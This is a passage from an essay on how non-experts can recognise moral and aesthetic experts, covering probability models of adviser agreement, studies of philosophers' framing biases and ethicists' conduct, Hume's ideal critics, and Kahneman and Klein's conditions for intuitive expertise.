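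(0.66¹³ × 0.34⁷) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 2.5.

A novice who started at even odds should now be about 71 percent sure that the adviser is the expert. If he had an answer key, he would typically find that the expert had 18 answers right, and the ratio would be about 1,570.

The table extends the calculation to other novices. The last column gives roughly how many questions a novice must ask before the expert's typical record favours her over a guesser by 20 to 1.

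| How often the novice is right | How often the expert agrees with him | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 230 |
| 70% | 66% | 57 |
| 80% | 74% | 25 |
| 90% | 82% | 14 |
| 100% (an answer key) | 90% | 8 |

A little competence therefore helps a novice recognize an expert, especially if the novice has known the adviser for years. But most pretenders do better than chance. A pretender who is right 70 percent of the time, like the novice, agrees with the novice 58 percent of the time, so 13 agreements in 20 favour the expert over the pretender by only about 1.2 to 1.

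As in the earlier example, a flatterer who agrees with the novice on all 20 questions can do better than the expert, with odds of about 258 to 1 in his favour. A novice who knew he was right only 70 percent of the time would be suspicious, because even a perfect adviser would agree with him on only 70 percent of questions and would have less than one chance in a thousand of agreeing on all 20. But the novice can't find out how often he is right without knowing the correct answers.

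A novice can defend himself against deliberate flattery by keeping his opinions to himself until the adviser has answered, but this does not help against a sincere pretender with the same upbringing. Suppose the novice and the pretender both repeat their community's beliefs on half the questions, and the pretender guesses at the rest. The two will agree 75 percent of the time, more often than the novice and the expert do.

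The model also assumes that the adviser is equally reliable on every question. Driver and Cholbi both think moral expertise can be limited to one area, and Cholbi gives the ethics of war as an example. A friend's good record on family quarrels may therefore be poor evidence that she is right about abortion.

### Whether philosophical training steadies moral judgment

A novice could avoid these calculations if a philosophy degree were a sign of good moral judgment. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, the survey that Bina and colleagues cite, found that the vast majority of philosophers thought philosophical training and experience contributed to moral expertise. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, defends an argument for giving trained philosophers the benefit of the doubt. Experiments have shown that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral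 intuitions, but according to this argument, that is no reason to distrust philosophers, just as mistakes by people who have never studied physics are no reason to distrust physicists. Jesper Ryberg had objected that chess beginners have hardly any intuitions about a difficult position, whereas anyone will answer a difficult moral question at once. Rini replies that laypeople are also quick to diagnose illnesses and decide whether a defendant is guilty, yet doctors and judges still know more.

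Although psychologists cannot score answers to disputed moral questions, they can test whether something that should not matter changes those answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups read pairs of moral dilemmas. Order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, reports a larger follow-up experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five from a runaway boxcar. In one version the killer diverts the boxcar onto a track where one person stands, and in another he pushes a hiker into its path. Among all participants,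 24 percent rated the two actions as morally equal if they read about the diversion first, compared with 45 percent if they read about the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable sign that order affected philosophers less. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the pair of actions they read about as equal rose from 26 to 56 percent when the order was reversed, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among the other philosophers. However, there were only about a hundred specialists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

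Wording had a larger effect. In one scenario, 800 people would die of a disease unless the authorities acted. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description said how many people would "die", but only 32 percent when it said how many would be "saved". The figures for other participants were 83 and 43 percent. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This made no detectable difference to the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues or already had stable opinions about them.

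Because Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the wordings at random, the 47-point gap implies that at least about 47 percent of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other description. If one programme is the right choice, each of those people would choose wrongly under one of the descriptions. Reaching this conclusion does not require knowing which programme is right, but it does require assuming that the two descriptions mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the wording should have mattered as much in the second scenario people read as in the first, but in the second their choices were closer to an even split.

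Later results have been mixed. In 2012, the order of the dilemmas also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Sixty-two percent accepted it after one order and 46 percent after the other. The second experiment found no detectable effect, with 59 and 62 percent accepting it.

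In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested philosophers and laypeople on five moral scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. Taken together, the framings affected both groups, with a somewhat larger but not significantly different effect on laypeople. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the swimmers saved or the fisherman killed, but philosophers' answers did not. Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects. Horvath and Wiegmann also found no sign of a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported in philosophers, whose judgments seemed to depend on whether they or someone else was acting. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that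 philosophers may be better than laypeople at resisting particular biases, but that only experiments can show which ones.

These experiments are good evidence that a philosophy degree does not reliably protect people from being influenced by the wording and order of questions, but much weaker evidence about who is right. A fanatic who gives the same answer however the question is worded would pass every test, and philosophers might still judge better than other people on questions where wording and order make no difference.

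### How ethicists behave

Someone looking for a moral adviser might also consider how moral philosophers live. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) collects 18 measures of ethicists' conduct or reputation, 15 of which showed no significant difference between ethicists and comparison groups. For instance, the researchers sent professors more than 3,000 emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62 percent, other philosophers 59 percent and professors in other fields 58 percent. Ethicists did worse on library books. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 percent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books. Across 17 of the measures combined, the researchers counted 20.8 percent of 8,477 observations of ethicists as breaches of a norm, and 21.1 percent of 9,568 observations of other philosophers.

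*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reports a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Sixty percent of the ethicists considered it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other fields. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors in other fields. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and concluded that ethicists had stronger moral attitudes but did not behave differently (quoted in Bioethics Today, *Are ethicists more or less ethical*). A survey of 368 professors in mainland China also found no significant differences on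 most issues.

To score conduct, the researchers had to assume some norms, such as that people should vote and answer students' emails. They had evidence that most ethicists accept several of these norms, including the one against eating meat, so the results are evidence about whether ethicists live by standards common in their profession. The results do not show whether those standards are correct, or whether ethicists are like McGrath's doctors who smoke, who know what they should do but don't do it. Either way, a novice seeking an adviser of good character has little reason to look in a philosophy department.

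### Evidence that could settle the dispute

No experiment could provide an outside check that involves no moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which results are good. But McGrath's argument depends only on the weaker claim that novices cannot check advisers without relying on the judgments in dispute, and researchers could test that claim.

Researchers could test Riaz's account by randomly assigning people with personal dilemmas to advisers. A year later, utilitarian, Kantian and religious judges who did not know which adviser each person had consulted would rate how things had turned out for everyone affected. If the judges ranked the advisers in much the same order, and the order held for new clients, novices would have an outside check on at least some moral advice. If judges from each tradition ranked different advisers highest, McGrath's doubts would extend even to everyday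 advice. The study should also include advisers who understand psychology but have no particular gift for ethics. If those advisers' clients did equally well, the results would not be evidence of moral knowledge.

Testing Driver's proposal would require a different experiment, in which the same adviser argues for one answer before one audience and the opposite answer before another. If both audiences were equally convinced, a convincing explanation would be a poor guide to the right answer, and we could conclude this without knowing which answer was right.

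This helps with abortion or eating meat only if skill carries over from everyday questions to contested ones. Researchers could put the contested questions to advisers who had done best on the everyday ones, choosing people with different teachers and backgrounds. If these advisers largely agreed while everyone else remained divided, and nothing else the advisers had in common explained their agreement, novices would have some reason to follow them. If the advisers disagreed as much as everyone else, the wedding couple could still trust their friend on everyday questions, but they would have no reason to take her word about abortion.

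## The view that good judges themselves set the standard

McGrath and most of her critics assume that a moral question has a right answer, which an adviser may miss. Many people doubt that questions about beauty have right answers. If a song is beautiful only because of the pleasure it gives, a listener who enjoys it has not overlooked some further fact, and an outside check would have nothing to compare her verdict with. One could conclude that everybody's taste is equally good, or that certain people's pleasure sets the standard for everyone, much as the winner of a talent contest is whoever the jury chooses. But the audience at a talent contest knows who is on the jury because the organizers appointed it, and nobody has appointed a jury for beauty.

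### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to reconcile two beliefs. The first is that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality of things, so nobody's feeling can be false. The second is that anyone who thought the minor poet John Ogilby as good as Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

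Hume's solution is that people are alike enough for certain qualities to please all of them, but that most people are in no state to feel the effect. A man with a fever does not rely on his palate. People call the colour that an object has for a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if colours exist only in the mind. Similarly, a poem's beauty is what a reader in the right state would feel. Hume gives five marks of such a reader:

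- **Delicacy:** she notices faint qualities, even when they are mixed with others.
- **Practice:** she knows the art well, and has read this particular poem more than once.
- **Comparison:** she has weighed works of many kinds and ages against each other. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire the bright colours of another crude one.
- **Freedom from prejudice:** she forgets that the author is her friend or rival, and puts herself in the place of the intended audience.
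- **Good sense:** she can follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

Hume wrote that the joint verdict of such people is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Philosophers now call them *ideal critics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume did not use this phrase, and that scholars disagree about whether he meant real people or imaginary, perfect ones. Hume did not expect even good judges to agree about everything. He thought a reader could prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken.

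Beauty, on this view, is what philosophers call a response-dependent concept. Kölbel (2016), in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, gives the general formula:

The concept applies to a thing if and only if the thing is disposed to cause a certain response in normal observers under normal conditions.

This is roughly Hume's standard if the response is pleasure and the observers are ideal critics. Kölbel himself defends a *judge-dependent* theory, on which a person is correct to call a thing beautiful if and only if it is disposed to delight that person under favourable conditions, such as being awake and sober. On this theory, two people with different tastes can disagree about a painting without either being wrong, and nobody is an expert on beauty for everyone.

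In Hume's theory, the joint verdict of good critics sets the standard, so there can be experts and also pretenders. Hume admitted that the question of how to tell them apart was embarrassing, but replied that it was a question of fact. People can investigate whether a critic is prejudiced just as they investigate other facts. So even if it makes no sense to check the joint verdict against anything outside it, a novice still needs an outside check on the judges.

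### The key in the barrel

Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste a barrel of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at both. But when the barrel is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key is an outside check, as the eclipse was in Goldman's example, because people with no palate can see it. However, it confirms only that there was iron and leather in the barrel. It does not confirm that the wine was otherwise good, or even that a hint of leather makes a wine worse, and some drinkers look for one in an old red. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, notes that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather and iron with a judgment of the wine's quality. The key also shows that each kinsman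 missed something, since neither tasted both, whereas Hume defines a delicate palate as one that lets nothing escape it.

Hume saw part of the difficulty. He wrote that if nobody had emptied the barrel, the kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. There is no comparable physical check for judgments of a poem or a painting.

The story does support the more modest claim that outsiders can find out who notices more. A host could hide a key in one of three jugs of the same wine, chosen at random each time, and ask a taster which jug held it. Someone guessing would be right ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. Where nobody can plant a key, there is another test, which *deep versus shallow accounts of beauty* compares to the eye test for a driving licence. A person who consistently distinguishes more shades of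 colour than others has more authority, provided that other people with sharp eyes draw the same distinctions. Kölbel accepts experts of this kind even though he thinks tastes differ. A cook may recognize ingredients, and an art historian a painter's technique, whether or not anyone shares their pleasures. How well real critics do in blind tests is a separate question, but a critic who passed would have shown only that she perceives accurately.

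### Whether the definition is circular

The best-known objection to Hume is that he defines good art by good judges and good judges by good art. Windsor quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of it:

1. Good works of art are those that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are those with the five marks.
3. Critics with the five marks are those who approve good works of art.

A novice could not get started, because he would have to know which works are good to identify the good critics, but would need those critics to tell him which works are good. Jeffrey Wieand replied that this is only a problem about knowledge, since the true judges' verdicts might make some things beautiful even if nobody can tell who the judges are. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless, and that people would have no reason to believe it existed.

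Kivy himself replied that a novice can recognize some of the marks without judging any art. Good sense shows in how someone handles other subjects, and a novice can easily find out whether a reviewer is married to the author. But Kivy thought that practice and comparison did depend on knowing which works are good. Windsor disagrees, because a critic must blame bad works as well as praise good ones, and so needs experience of both. If Windsor is right, a novice could check these two marks by counting the concerts a critic has attended.

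Someone can go to a thousand concerts with a clear head and an open mind and still lack delicacy, the remaining trait. Kivy suggested that people who feel strongly about events in their own lives probably have delicate taste too. But Hume recommended cultivating taste to people whose passions were too easily stirred, and Windsor points out that this advice suggests they did not already have delicate taste.

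In place of the key, Hume used the rules of art, which are generalizations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. He imagined a good critic silencing a bad one by stating a rule, giving examples whose effect the bad critic feels, and showing that the rule also applies to a passage that had not affected him. In Windsor's illustration, two visitors to the National Gallery in London argue about Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too big, which the other had not noticed. After several such episodes, the second visitor has reason to think the first has more delicate taste.

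This works only if they agree that the size of the hand is a fault. Windsor allows that the size might not be a fault in a cubist painting, and a third visitor might think it makes Caravaggio's scene more dramatic. Anyone can measure the hand, but deciding whether it spoils the picture takes taste. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests such rules may help expose pretenders by revealing inconsistencies in their responses. But a pretender with consistent bad taste would pass, as with Cholbi's tests for moral advisers.

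### The test of time

Windsor thinks Hume escapes the circle because we can identify good works without first identifying good judges. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London. Friendship, envy and fashion can make a bad poet famous for a while, but they do not influence foreigners and later generations in the same way. The rules of art come from works that have lasted, and those rules help to identify the judges.

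Long admiration passes Goldman's test of agreement as evidence of quality only if later admirers would have stopped admiring a bad work, but many people who admire Homer learned to at school. Hume wrote that every convert to a great poet brings about new conversions. He was explaining how good taste spreads, but this also means that the admirers are less independent than their number suggests.

Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and his reputation recovered only in the early twentieth. Art historians often blame a rival painter, Giovanni Baglione, for the decline and credit a critic, Roberto Longhi, with the recovery. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration as long as it becomes general and lasts. Not all of Hume's own judgments have lasted. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but far more people now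 read *The Pilgrim's Progress* than anything by Addison.

Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, defends a weaker version of the test, in which survival counts in a work's favour but failure to survive does not count against it. Works disappear in fires, and critics have systematically undervalued artists because of their sex, race or class. Robson requires a work to win the approval of "suitable" critics in different periods, but deliberately does not say who they are. A novice trying to identify good judges would therefore need to know who they are before using the test. Counting everyone's approval avoids this circularity, but the test then measures only lasting popularity.

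Even a perfect test of time would give a novice little help in choosing a critic. Pretenders can praise Homer as readily as anyone, just as they can condemn cruelty done for fun. To show good judgment, a critic would have to pick out lasting works while they were new, and she would probably die before anyone could check her choices.

### Levinson's "real problem"

Suppose a novice finds people with all five marks. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that Hume's real problem was to explain why the novice should care what they enjoy. A man who loves the popular painter Thomas Kinkade may learn that ideal critics prefer Caravaggio, but he is not an ideal critic, and he already has pictures that give him pleasure.

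Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarizes Levinson's theory, which supports an argument along these lines:

1. Works that have stood the test of time probably have a great deal to offer.
2. Ideal critics are people who can appreciate those masterpieces fully.
3. So when ideal critics find another work rewarding, it probably has a great deal to offer too.
4. Someone who wants the most rewarding experiences of art therefore has reason to develop a taste like theirs.

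This gives the man a reason to try Caravaggio, but it changes the role of the critics. Riggle notes that Levinson prefers to say that critics track artistic value rather than create it. If they track it, they could get it wrong, and it makes sense after all to ask for an outside check on their verdicts. If their pleasure creates the value instead, the man can agree that Caravaggio is better, in that sense of the word, and go on buying Kinkades. Curt Ducasse, in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed*, granted that there are connoisseurs of beauty but denied that their judgments are "binding" on anyone. He could not see what "binding" would mean here unless other people had a duty to lie about their feelings.

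The fourth step also has a drawback, which Riggle (2015) illustrates in *On the Aesthetic Ideal* with a character called Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to teach him to appreciate everything. Oliver is tempted but fears losing his attachment to the works that matter most to him, and he may not be able to find out in advance whether he would be glad of the change. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people's responses to art depend so much on their character and history that they are unlikely to know how an ideal version of themselves would respond.

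A less ambitious use of critics avoids much of this. Stephanie Ross's book *Two Thumbs Up* recommends choosing a critic who suits the person asking. A reader can then check, without any expertise, how well the critic's recommendations predict what she enjoys. That track record doesn't test Levinson's claim about what she would like after years of training. To test that, she would have to go through the training, which might create the new pleasure instead of revealing what she had been missing.

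### Ideal judges in ethics

Hume held a similar view of morality. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, he thought that sound moral and aesthetic judgments both require a "general point of view", from which people set their own interests aside. Someone who takes this point of view can admire the strength of an enemy's fortifications while still wishing they were in ruins. Modern *ideal observer* theories of ethics hold that an action is right if and only if a person who knew all the relevant facts, was impartial and thought clearly would approve of it. If such a theory is true, the judgments of ideal observers make moral answers right, which would explain why only moral judgments can show which answers are right.

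The theory helps a novice rule out some advisers. On factory farming, for example, he can find out who doesn't know the conditions on pig farms and who owns shares in one. To choose among the rest, he must decide what impartiality requires. A judge who gives a pig's pain the same weight as similar pain in a human is impartial only if pigs matter as much as people do; otherwise he is sentimental, so the novice would have to settle part of the moral question before he could pick a judge.

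He could avoid this by describing the observers in morally neutral terms, such as fully informed and consistent. But then they might not agree, since a fanatic can also be fully informed and consistent. Kölbel mentions that the philosopher David Lewis, in a 1989 paper, defined value by what people like us are disposed to respond to in a certain way, but gave up the assumption that we are all alike before the end of the paper.

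The test of time is less help in ethics than in art. Writers of every age have praised justice and prudence, but Hume observed that part of this agreement is only verbal, because the words already express praise. Homer's prudent Ulysses lies even when he has no need to, while in the French writer Fénelon's version of the story, Ulysses's son risks his life to tell the truth. Even when people agreed about particular practices, they sometimes agreed on terrible ones, such as slavery, which by Hume's time had lasted longer than Homer's reputation.

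Ideal critics who disagree about Ovid and Horace can each read what they like, but a legislature has to decide whether to allow abortion even if ideal observers would disagree about it. Hume would not treat moral differences as he treated differences of taste. Although readers had admired Homer for two thousand years, Hume trusted his own judgment that the cruelty of some of Homer's heroes was a real flaw in the poems. He thought that a man who is confident of his moral standard will not set it aside for any writer.

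## The view that skill itself depends on feedback

Hume's reader keeps his own moral standard because he is confident of it. Psychologists who study judgment have found that confidence is a poor sign of being right, and many of them think people develop good intuitive judgment only if they find out how their earlier judgments turned out. On this view, a field without usable feedback will mostly produce people who are confident but unskilled. McGrath allowed that there may be moral experts whom nobody can identify. If the psychologists' view holds for ethics and art, the problem is worse, because there may be few experts to find.

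### The physician whose forecasts came true

In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for recognizing typhoid in its first stages. He believed the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before diagnosing them. His diagnoses were always right, but he was also spreading the infection from mouth to mouth on his unwashed hands. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) takes the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas, who judged the physician a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary.

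Robin Hogarth had used this example in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked learning environment*, where feedback is missing, late or misleading. In a *kind* environment, feedback is prompt, accurate and representative of the cases a person will have to judge. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day whether she was right, and her forecast does not affect the weather. The physician also got plenty of prompt feedback, but his own examinations had produced the results he saw, so each new case made him more confident in a method that did not work.

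An outsider would have been fooled too, because Goldman's novice trusts someone whose checkable predictions keep coming true, and anyone on the ward could see that these patients fell ill. A track record is therefore good evidence of skill only if the predictor does not cause what she predicts. The prediction of the Santa Fe eclipse meets this condition, but moral advice often doesn't, because people who take advice usually try to make it work.

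### The applicants nobody sees

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a more ordinary way feedback can mislead. An employer who hires the applicants who do well on a test later learns how they perform. She can discover that she hired a bad worker, but not that she turned away a good one, because she never sees the rejected applicants work.

Suppose a firm uses a test unrelated to the work to choose 100 of 1,000 applicants, 70 percent of whom would do the job well. In the second column of the table, the firm also gives each new employee a mentor, and half of those who would otherwise have failed now succeed. The third column describes another firm, with a job that only 20 percent of applicants could do well and a test that does pick out better workers.

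| | Useless test, easy job | Useless test, easy job, mentors | Useful test, hard job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired applicants who do well | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Rejected applicants who would have done well if hired | 630 of 900 (70%) | 765 of 900 (85%) | 150 of 900 (17%) |

An employer normally sees only the first row, where the useless test seems to be right as much as 85 percent of the time and the useful one only half the time. The second row shows that the first firm would have done just as well by hiring at random. The useful test raised the share of good workers among those hired from 20 percent to 50 percent.

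To correct its mistake, the first firm would have to hire some people with low scores and give them mentors too. Following up the rejected applicants would not be enough. If 70 percent of them did well in similar jobs elsewhere, without mentors, the firm would compare this with its own 85 percent and credit the test with the difference. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who gives his best service to the customers he expects to tip well. To find out whether he can spot them, he would have to serve some of them badly and some of the others well, which might lose him money. In a formal model published in 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions under which people could become and remain confident in poor judgment.

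Interviewers occasionally do find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a case from 1979, when the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of the impression they made in interviews. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, they and the students originally chosen showed no meaningful differences in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. Without the legislature's intervention, the interviewers would have seen only the successes of the students they had picked.

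### Two traditions and two conditions

Some professionals nevertheless have remarkable intuitions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who started from opposing views, tried to explain why some professionals have them and others do not in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

Gary Klein belonged to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people at work. He and his colleagues found that the commander of a firefighting crew usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if he foresaw no problem. They had expected commanders to choose between two plans. Other researchers in this tradition interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but when the researchers asked about particular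 babies, they identified a range of signs. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Daniel Kahneman worked in the heuristics and biases tradition, the study of errors in judgment. While serving in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about individual candidates. He called this the "illusion of validity". He had also read a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every case. In a later review of 136 comparisons, the formulas were more accurate in 63, the human judges in 8, and neither in the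 other 65.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about many issues, but mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. It follows that people can acquire skilled intuition only under two conditions:

1. **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between cues that people could identify and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
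2. **A chance to learn the regularities.** People need long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but over time they win more than bad players. Picking individual shares is different, because if public information could predict how a share will do, its price would already reflect that information. A trader can practise for thirty years when there is nothing to learn. Some traders will still do well by luck, and Kahneman and Klein think these traders are especially likely to become overconfident.

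### Why confidence is a poor guide

People cannot tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than how good it is. Several flimsy pieces of evidence that repeat each other can therefore make someone very sure. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people who can construct a simple and coherent story will feel confident whether or not it is well grounded.

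Dana and colleagues tested this with interviews in which some answers were meaningless. Each of 76 students questioned another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grades for a semester. In one group, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through and chose "yes" or "no" by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in the question. None of the interviewers noticed anything wrong. Interviewers in this group averaged 2.85 on a four-point scale of agreement that they could infer a lot about the person, compared with 2.72 for those who had received truthful answers to the same type of question. The difference was not statistically significant.

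The interviews also seemed to make the predictions worse. The correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Assuming that students would repeat their earlier average gave 0.65, and the interviewers knew that average. The experiment used only five interviewees, and a second experiment found no significant harm, so the first is stronger evidence about confidence than about accuracy. In a third experiment, participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

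This overconfidence also occurs outside interviews. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90 percent confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case study. A moral adviser who has thought about a family's quarrel for weeks may likewise be surer than a stranger without being right more often.

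### Skill that comes in patches

In 1992 James Shanteau had proposed another explanation for the contrast between impressive and disappointing experts. According to Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, researchers had studied different professions. Those who found experts wanting had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had looked at fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same. Kahneman and Klein summarize his comparison of occupations:

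| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

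Kahneman and Klein think experts are normally good at some tasks in their field and worse at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, therefore argue that researchers should assess experts on specific tasks in their field, not by general traits.

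A good record on questions that a novice can check is therefore weaker evidence about an expert's other answers than Goldman suggested. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap. A novice can easily check her record on sales, but it is little evidence of how well she judges shares.

Novices also can't always rely on experts to say where their own skill ends. Klein has found that engineers and weather forecasters usually decline to give opinions outside their competence, perhaps because their mistakes have direct consequences for them. Kahneman points to psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get enough feedback on their short-term judgments to become confident about their long-term ones, for which feedback is sparse and ambiguous. An adviser who sometimes says "I don't know"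 shares a habit with real experts, but pretenders can easily copy it.

### Later evidence and objections

A review of 29 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, supports Shanteau's contrast. The studies compared the judgments of 1,032 people on 43 tasks with the correct answers. The average correlation was 0.42, but it was only 0.22 in psychology and as high as 0.58 in other professional areas. The correlation in psychology was still above zero, so a difficult environment may leave people with a little skill. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use the characteristics of tasks to explain why experts are more skilled in some fields than in others. Martire and colleagues' 2025 distinction between "show-it" and "know-it" performances sorts tasks in a similar way.

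Hogarth and colleagues have since refined the idea of a wicked environment by comparing the cases a person learned from with the cases she now has to judge. A personnel manager may have had years of accurate feedback about a test, but if the local university then lowers its admission standards without her knowledge, her experience will mislead her about this year's graduates. An adviser who is wise about familiar moral problems could go wrong in the same way when a new technology creates an unfamiliar one. Hogarth and colleagues also note that kindness is a matter of degree. If chance strongly influences outcomes, people in a kind environment may predict less well than people in some wicked ones, so calling an environment wicked identifies a source of error but not its size.

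Kahneman and Klein also think that where an environment provides valid cues and good feedback, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled. But not everyone who works in such an environment becomes an expert. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often overlooked important factors and were too impressed by a player's looks. A novice therefore still has to find out which people in such an environment have learned from it.

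A more serious objection is that it can be hard to tell whether an environment is regular without looking at how well people do in it. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-range political forecasting is impossible largely from the fact that Philip Tetlock's experts failed to beat newspaper readers. But those experts might have failed because they used poor methods. Researchers who treat the failure as proof that there was nothing to learn cannot also use that conclusion as an independent explanation of the failure. The argument about share prices is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect failure before anyone has tested a trader. Shanteau's list of favourable conditions has a related weakness, since it includes agreement among experts and the common use of decision aids, which a field may have because its experts are already good.

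### An ethics consultant at work

Some hospitals have ethics consultants, who advise staff and families on questions such as whether to keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator. Parts of this work meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Similar conflicts come up repeatedly, and within a day or two a consultant can often see whether a conversation has calmed a family or whether the nurses still object. With enough practice, she could become very good at helping people reach a decision.

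The consultant gets much worse feedback on whether the decision was right. Suppose she supports turning off the ventilator because the doctors think the patient has almost no chance of recovery. He dies, as they expected, but he would also have died if they had been wrong, because he needed the ventilator to survive long enough to recover. She is like an employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Better medical records could help her judge the prognosis, but not whether a one-in-fifty chance of recovery was worth another month of suffering.

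She may even learn the wrong lesson from the feedback she does get. Families thank her when they feel at peace with a decision, and administrators are pleased when nobody complains. If she takes gratitude and silence as signs that she was right, she will learn to recommend what people find easiest to accept. The hospital could then have good evidence that she resolves conflicts but none that her moral judgment is better than anyone else's.

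Ordinary moral life provides another kind of feedback. A child who takes a friend's toy sees the friend cry and hears from a parent that it was wrong. This feedback is quick and plentiful, and it probably helps explain why people agree so widely about simple cases. However, much of it comes from people who already hold the community's moral views, so if the community is wrong, their approval confirms the error and passes it on. When a boy from a slave-owning family treated slaves as property, nearly everyone whose opinion he had learned to value would have approved.

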